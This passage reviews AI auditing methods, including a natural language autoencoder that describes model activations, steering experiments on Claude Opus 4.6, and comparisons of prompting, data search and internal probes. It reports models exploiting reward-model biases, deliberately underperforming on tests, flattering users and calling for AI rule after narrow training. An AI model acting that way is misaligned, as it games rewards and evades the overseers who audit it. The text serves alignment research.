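Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a check into the method itself. Their natural language autoencoder has two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone:

loss = average of ‖activation − reconstructed activation‖²

The describing model receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer, which encourages it to include what the activation contains. The reconstructions explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. However, the loss doesn't require each sentence to be true, and the descriptions contain false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

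Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers trust recurring themes more than specific details. They tested only claims about the text, which are easy to verify, and the results may not hold for claims about what a model is thinking.

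An analyst can test a description causally by editing it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description showed it planning to end with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, reconstructed an activation from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. The model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In a separate case, Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the team to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. Those examples are stronger evidence than the descriptions alone.

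The team also tested a new agent on the model from the hidden-objectives game. Even without access to the training data, the agent could use the autoencoder's descriptions to discover that the model was exploiting known biases of reward models. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help.

Two details weaken this result. The describing model started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also read the documents about the invented study and might mention them from memory. However, a version trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, so the activations seem to matter. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. This change could favour their own tool.

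### Where the simpler method wins

In the same experiment, searching the right training data worked as well as any other method. Agents that could search the pre-training text often typed "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, and the descriptions didn't help them further. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they assumed the fault lay there and searched it instead of the pre-training text. The descriptions did help these agents.

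Prompting outperforms other methods when the behaviour shows in ordinary answers or when unusual formats bring it out. On AuditBench, chat alone was enough to reliably find flattery and self-promotion. Karvonen and colleagues found that simple prompting also did well at detecting a model's false statements, and Bauer and colleagues say that reading a model's written reasoning often gives the same insight as an oracle. Oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained further on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat linear probes, which take far less work to train.

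Internal methods have done better in other conditions. On Minder and colleagues' 33 models, an agent using internal methods beat one that could only chat with the models. The first agent had the base model for comparison, and most of the training was narrow. The chat-only agent also lacked scaffolded prompting, the technique that made the largest difference on AuditBench. Prompting can fail too. In a 2025 game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

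Searching the training data can miss what a model learned if the data doesn't state it. A model trained on bad medical advice may call for AI to rule over people, but a search of that advice would find no such call. A search of the number sequences that gave another model a preference for cats would find no mention of cats.
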